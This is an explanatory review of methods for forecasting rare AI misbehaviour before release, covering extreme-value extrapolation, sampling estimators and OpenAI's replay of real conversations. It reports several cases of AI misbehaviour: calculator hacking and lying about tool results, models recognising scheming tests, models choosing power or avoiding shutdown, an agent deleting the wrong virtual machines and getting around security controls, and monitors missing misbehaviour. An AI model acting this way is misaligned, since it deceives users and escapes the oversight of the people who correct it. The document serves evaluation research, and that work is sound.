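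### Why the line might be straight

The method relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the highest of many random draws. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the highest one, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three shapes. One applies to some quantities with a fixed ceiling and another to those with very heavy tails, where enormous values are fairly common. The third, the Gumbel distribution, covers many cases in between, including draws from a bell curve. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding x is

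S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β)

For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

which is a straight line with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues argue that if the highest score follows this distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores must have the same straight form.

The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel group. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with an analogy to training. When developers train a model with more computation, the logarithm of its average −log p on ordinary text tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. Trying more prompts is also a kind of search for a high probability, so it might follow a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line will be straight.

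Even a distribution in the Gumbel group may not give a useful line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that log S is not linear for a bell curve, although the bell curve belongs to the group. Its tail looks straight over a short stretch, but a forecast may have to cover several powers of ten.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three quantities. The first, worst-query risk, is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, or queries. They forecast it as p(n), which in the example is 0.13 for 100,000 prompts.

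Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the tester starts from the threshold and finds the corresponding share of prompts on the line. In the example, the line reaches a probability of 0.1 at about 1 prompt in 51,000. This measure suits a developer who wants to know how many prompts produce the behaviour routinely.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of n prompts:

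1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one prompt produces the behaviour, can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.002%, but the aggregate risk is 86%. A safeguard that blocks the worst prompts would barely reduce the aggregate risk in that case.

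### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for information on each. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast behaviour on 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal.

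On worst-query risk, the average log error was 1.7 for the paper's method and 2.4 for the baseline. These errors are in powers of ten, so they correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

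Errors of that size matter less than they seem to, because the true probabilities were very small and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence, which is tiny because the model can give the same information in many other sentences. The tests therefore mostly measured how well the method forecasts the probability of a sentence, rather than the probability of a harmful answer.

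The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Fewer underestimates are safer, because an underestimate gives the developer false confidence. But an unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so the method tends to overestimate this risk. The gap in accuracy was larger for behaviour frequency, where the average log error was 0.80 for the method and 3.66 for the baseline. The baseline's bell curve was moderately wrong about the most dangerous prompts, which made its estimates of how common they are very wrong. For aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000, the average log error was 1.3 for the method and 2.5 for the baseline.

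Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Each subject had only 100,000 requests, too few for a second, separate trial of that size, so the result depends on few independent tests at the largest scale.

In a smaller experiment, closer to the question developers care about, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (a log error of 0.17). Assuming that the worst prompt after release would be no worse than the worst one in the test was off by a factor of 3 (a log error of 0.47). When the highest probability of a key term rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 after release, the method predicted this 75%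 of the time. They do not report how often it gave false alarms, which a developer would also need to know to decide whether to act on a warning.

They also tested behaviour that no one was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical advice, and answered multiple-choice questions that offered it more power or a way to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are needed for the questions where no test prompt made the bad answer more likely than not. On those questions, both errors were higher and closer together, at 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

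### How much depends on ten prompts

The line is based on only ten scores, and another sample of prompts would give a different line. In the worked example, if the score had risen 30% less with each tenfold increase, starting from the same threshold for 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.07 instead of 0.13. If it had risen 30% more, the forecast would be 0.20.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize the similar practice of fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales. Ordinary least squares assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but they come from the same samples and some are noisier than others. Both objections also apply to ten ranked scores, the highest of which is the noisiest. Kazdan and colleagues also show that a curve with two components can mislead when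 one component dominates the range that the tester can practically measure and the other dominates beyond it. They instead model how success rates vary from prompt to prompt, using the number of successes and attempts on each one.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues tend to be too high. The forecasting method assigns each of the top scores a fixed rarity, such as 1 in 1,000 for the highest. But the true rarity of the highest score varies between samples, and on a logarithmic scale it is greater on average than the assigned value. Scores therefore appear to rise faster with rarity than they do. A different rule for assigning rarity can remove this bias, but not the noise.

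### Prompts that the test did not include

When the test leaves out some kinds of prompt, the forecast tends to be too low, which is the more dangerous error. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and in their main tests they used a single set of instructions to generate all the requests on a subject. Real users' prompts are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

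The researchers chose one set to illustrate a large error. They fitted the line to the top scores from 250 prompts and used it to forecast the worst score among 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second group was only about eight times as large as the first.

The test and the later prompts can differ in this way even when they come from the same mix. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contained text that a program had optimized to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a set of 891 will usually include at least one. If the test includes none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary attempts. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the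 common ones can succeed. A trigger is the extreme case, because prompts without it may produce no near misses to extrapolate from.

The problem gets worse if the mix of prompts changes after release. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack on the password and the later prompts from the other types, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, which makes rare kinds of prompt far more likely to appear.

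Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst behaviour becomes easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a developer could train a leading model this way.

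### Measuring small probabilities with fewer replies

Estimating p by sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 replies, 500 replies will probably contain no example. The estimate will then be zero, and the score will not be finite.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its hidden states, sample replies from that version, and correct for how much likelier it is to write each one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and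 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The second figure depends heavily on the grader, because one that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would flag 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. But the same procedure flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to account for most of the Llama result, unless Llama's harmless replies are much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

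Rewording the requests, without attempting a jailbreak, changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 1 in 5,000 with the original wording and 45% with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the danger. A representative test needs to include the wordings people use as well as the subjects they ask about.

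Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new prompts. The forecasts were good, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. The second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and because each request had 25 rewordings, nearly every request must have appeared in both.

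Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolating by searching for rare cases in stages. Their program sends random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, and generates variations that are at least as extreme. It repeats this until it reaches the level of interest, then multiplies together the shares of prompts that passed each stage. If it keeps the top 10% twice and 30% of the last group reaches that level, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their weights.

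The resulting probability applies to strings of tokens that the program assembled from another model's vocabulary. These strings look little like what users write, so Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will meet the problem. They measured excessively long and repetitive replies, which a program can score without judgement. Measuring subtler behaviour would need a grader that can tell which of two harmless replies came closer to being harmful.

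Like Anthropic's tool Bloom, all of these methods measure only behaviour that someone has already described.

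## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A forecast from a sample of prompts depends on how well the sample represents real use, but testers usually write their prompts or choose them for difficulty. Partly for that reason, tests before release often fail to predict what a model does once people use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evaluation gap. In one study it cites, researchers trained models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models' benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

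Williams and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the gap to tests that cover too narrow a range of situations, use atypical prompts and can be recognized as tests by the models. In June 2026 they published deployment simulation, a method meant to avoid all three problems. They take real conversations between users and the current model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI replays hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations to estimate how often things will go wrong, whereas AISI replayed a single incident to find out why it happened.

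### The five steps

Call the unreleased model X and the model now in use Y.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the replies that the grader flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
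5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

The prompts are typical because real users wrote them, and they contain few signs of a test. Coverage depends on replaying enough conversations and on how well the audit detects problems in them. A developer can increase coverage by using more computation, without having to think of new test questions.

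The last step is unusual because a score on an ordinary safety test is hard to check against anything. Nobody expects a model that fails on 5% of hard prompts to fail 5% of the time in real use. But a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies can be compared with the actual rate and found to be wrong.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as a model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

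### Forecasting whether a behaviour will become more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know whether it will behave worse than the last one. OpenAI usually checks this with "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with replaying real conversations in 27 cases, covering three changes of model and the nine kinds of content in the challenging prompts.

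In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed, which would happen about one time in 32 if they were equally good.

Three of the five disagreements concern extremism. None of the models failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change, which was scored as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. Scoring predictions of no change as wrong is fair when a test has become too easy to show any change, but a harder set of extremism prompts might have closed much of the gap between the two methods.

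For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in eight cases and the challenging prompts did so in nine, so neither was much better than chance. This weakens the headline figure of 92% for large changes, because a developer who sees a forecast rise can't know before release whether the change will be large.

### Forecasting the rate itself

The simulation also forecasts the rate of each behaviour. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

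Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Any sensible guess will correlate with the truth, because some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods, but the worst error is 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the assumption of no change.

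| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked well in the first three rows. The rate of lying about tools (misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result) more than tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. In the last three rows, the old rate would have been a better forecast than the simulation's.

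To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with a standard measure of surprise:

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast share of replies and q is the real share. The loss is lowest when p equals q. The researchers had predicted, in a advance registration, that the simulation would have a lower average loss than assuming no change. The simulation had a lower loss on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (p-value 0.66), so the prediction failed.

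The average depends heavily on a few behaviours, because this measure gives more weight to common ones and penalises forecasts that are far too low. The simulation lost nearly ten times as much on calculator hacking as it gained on hate. It lost even more on made-up facts, and without that one behaviour it would have had the better average. Williams and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that the replay has a bias of its own. If a behaviour hardly changes between models, the bias is larger than the change, and the old rate is a better forecast. The simulation was closer than the old rate on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine.

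The simulation had a lower loss than the challenging prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped rate. Both corrections made their method look worse, and they published the results from every stage.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13).

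### Calculator hacking

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for a behaviour introduced by GPT-5.1, in which the model did arithmetic in its web browser but acted as though it had run a search. A user who sees that a model has searched the web may assume that it checked its answer against a source, when it only did arithmetic.

OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training in a way the developer did not intend. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". That wording suggests that training rewarded using the search tool whether or not the search served a purpose. If so, the cause resembles that of the goblins, because in both cases a reward for something desirable was also given for a superficial imitation of it. Neither Sheahan and Carroll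 nor the main study identifies the reward responsible.

It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. Their automated audit found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's release with conversations from GPT-5. Replaying an older model's conversations can therefore reveal misbehaviour that the older model did not show.

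This is encouraging, but it is one success with one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit could easily have missed it. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for that model, so about 200,000 replayed conversations would have contained three or four cases, well below the ten that Williams and colleagues assume their audit needs. At the real rate, there would have been about 70 cases.

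OpenAI has also published some direct evidence on how well its graders detect things they have no instructions to look for. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model in April 2026, OpenAI describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. When OpenAI removed the description of a category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases in that category at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. This suggests that most new kinds of serious misbehaviour would have shown up in the records but not been reviewed by a person.

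### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users start sending different prompts, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the real model runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. Write r(X→Y) for the rate when model X replays conversations from model Y, and r(X) for X's real rate. Then

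r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full error of the forecast. On the right, the first bracket compares old conversations with new ones while everything else stays the same. The second bracket compares the replay with reality on the same conversations, so it measures only the faults of the replay. The two brackets can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

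Most of the large errors came from the second bracket, the error introduced by the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from the one that serves users, which they have since corrected. The error was plausibly largest for calculator hacking because that behaviour involves the browser, which is one of the things a replay has to imitate.

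This result is better for OpenAI than the opposite would have been, because engineers can fix problems with a replay but can't know in advance what users will ask next month.

However, users' requests change with the time of year, and OpenAI edits the system prompt and other settings while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues calculated the rates week by week and found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. The difference between models was larger only for the behaviours that changed most.

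Chance may also explain a good part of the variation. The GPT-5 sample contains about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A behaviour with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once in an average week, so its measured weekly rate would jump between zero and several times the true rate even if the true rate stayed constant.

If rates really change as much within a release as they appear to, a single rate for a model means little without dates. Two models can also seem to differ because one served users in September and the other in January. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from long periods, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

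### Whether a model can tell a replay from a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested. They also searched the reasoning for "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about how the model will be overseen or scored.

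| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the user or developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
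| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across all the traditional tests, the copy classed 98.9 to 100% of conversations as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. It seems to have mistaken real traffic for tests when people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

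A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. On AIME, the copy identified nearly every conversation as a test, but the model rarely reasoned about scoring. The figures for the scheming tests are more worrying. Those tests are meant to find out how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real, but the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in more than a quarter of cases.

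The replay does much better, but in these measurements GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In a replay before release, the new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might detect that it did not write them. Repeating the measurement with a new model and old conversations would show whether it does.

Some tests may look like tests whatever their format. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the setting. A model given an unusually high-stakes task may reasonably suspect a test, because few people give models such tasks today. The paper argues that this need not spoil the result, as long as the model will face the same tasks after release and be just as suspicious then. An unrealistic setting is a bigger problem, because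 it disappears when the model goes into use.

Real traffic can also serve as a baseline for ordinary tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model's reasoning mentions a test in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. That remark may be useful in itself. The report also notes that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

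### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires the model to write only one reply, but a coding agent may call tools hundreds of times before it answers, and each call can read or change files, servers and websites. The original state of those systems is often no longer available. Running an unreleased model on live systems would also risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

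Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. The model that played the tools had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result to the same call and reproduce failures such as a broken connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
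- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the model simulating the tools had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A judge that couldn't tell the sessions apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

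A score near 50% shows only that this judge could not find a difference, not that there is none. The result also depends on the new model acting much as the old one did, because the original session is little help once the new model does something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported 42% for the new model GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol itself as the judge. Either Sol is better at spotting fakes or its sessions had drifted further from the originals.

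It is more useful to check whether the simulation reproduces the real rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, these rates matched those in the real sessions within the margin of error.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two other ways to make tests realistic. DISH runs the model inside the real software that agents use instead of an imitation. With LURE, testers replay a real agent session and add a test request at the end. This lets them test rare and dangerous requests in a believable setting, even when a random sample of traffic might never contain them. But testers can't use LURE to forecast how often a failure would occur after release, because nobody knows how often users would make those requests.

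### A public version for outside auditors

Only a developer has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested what an outsider could do with public ones. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations released.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They still correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

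Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is understandable given the age of the conversations. But the errors in 95% of their predictions range up to a factor of 11 in either direction. An auditor could use this to tell whether a behaviour is common or rare, but usually not whether a new model is somewhat better or worse than the last.

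WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate close to the real one. It was weakest on the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned, as expected from short chats with models that mostly had no tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error on the deception-related behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most, which makes sense because a grader needs to know how sure the model was.

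They then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with 10,000 prompts each and GPT-5.4 Thinking as the grader. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 out of 55 pairs in the same order. This is odd, because Petri generates extreme situations and WildChat is full of everyday ones. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations, and the evidence doesn't favour either. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

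They also worried that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models, so they repeated the comparison with o3 as the grader and got almost the same order. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a grader from another company would have been a better check.

### What a replay leaves out

The accuracy figures cover only OpenAI's models and part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API and any conversation with an attached file. People may well discuss different things in temporary chats than in chats that OpenAI keeps.

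The graders are the same before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but hides their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases in both the replay and real traffic, the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice the forecast. Graders for deception also depend on the model's reasoning being honest and readable.

Each replay generates a single reply, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, although they describe those experiments as preliminary. The single-reply limit could matter for faults that build up over a conversation. Gemma's replies became more despairing over eight turns, each written with its own earlier replies in context. If a calmer model had written the first seven, Gemma's eighth might have been calm as well.

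The method mostly misses rare and severe harms. OpenAI says it can't measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues propose oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards. The method could also supply typical prompts for an extreme-value forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Neither approach would help with a tool or ability that users have never had, because old conversations contain no requests for it. For such cases, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and tests aimed at particular dangers.

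### Use in later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method, and its later system cards show that the fifth step is hard in practice. By the time it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had changed the replay so much that it could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates. OpenAI said it would prioritise such checks in future. The changes seem to have improved the replay. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own ChatGPT conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

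For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had Sol and GPT-5.5 replay the same conversations and compared the two simulations. If replaying halves the rate of a behaviour for both models, the ratio between them will still be right. The comparison suggested that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many behaviours. It names four behaviours that passed this test, but with 20 behaviours, about two would pass even if nothing had changed.

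The warning was clearer in simulated coding work, where Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without asking or getting around security controls. In one real case, a user had authorized deleting three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others and deleted work on those. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of Sol. This match is some of the best evidence so far that the method works for agents.

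In September, OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation for GPT-6 Astra, using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Yet in AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra tried to attack outside targets far more often than Sol. Both results can be right, because most of the staff's tasks presumably had a permitted solution, while AISI built its scenarios to tempt a model into breaking the rules.

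Astra may get fewer flags because it behaves better on ordinary work, or because OpenAI's monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. The monitor relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. Tomek Korbak, one of the main contributors to the simulation study, told the news site Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by this trend. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by grading both models' sessions again on their actions alone and checking whether Astra still gets half as many flags.
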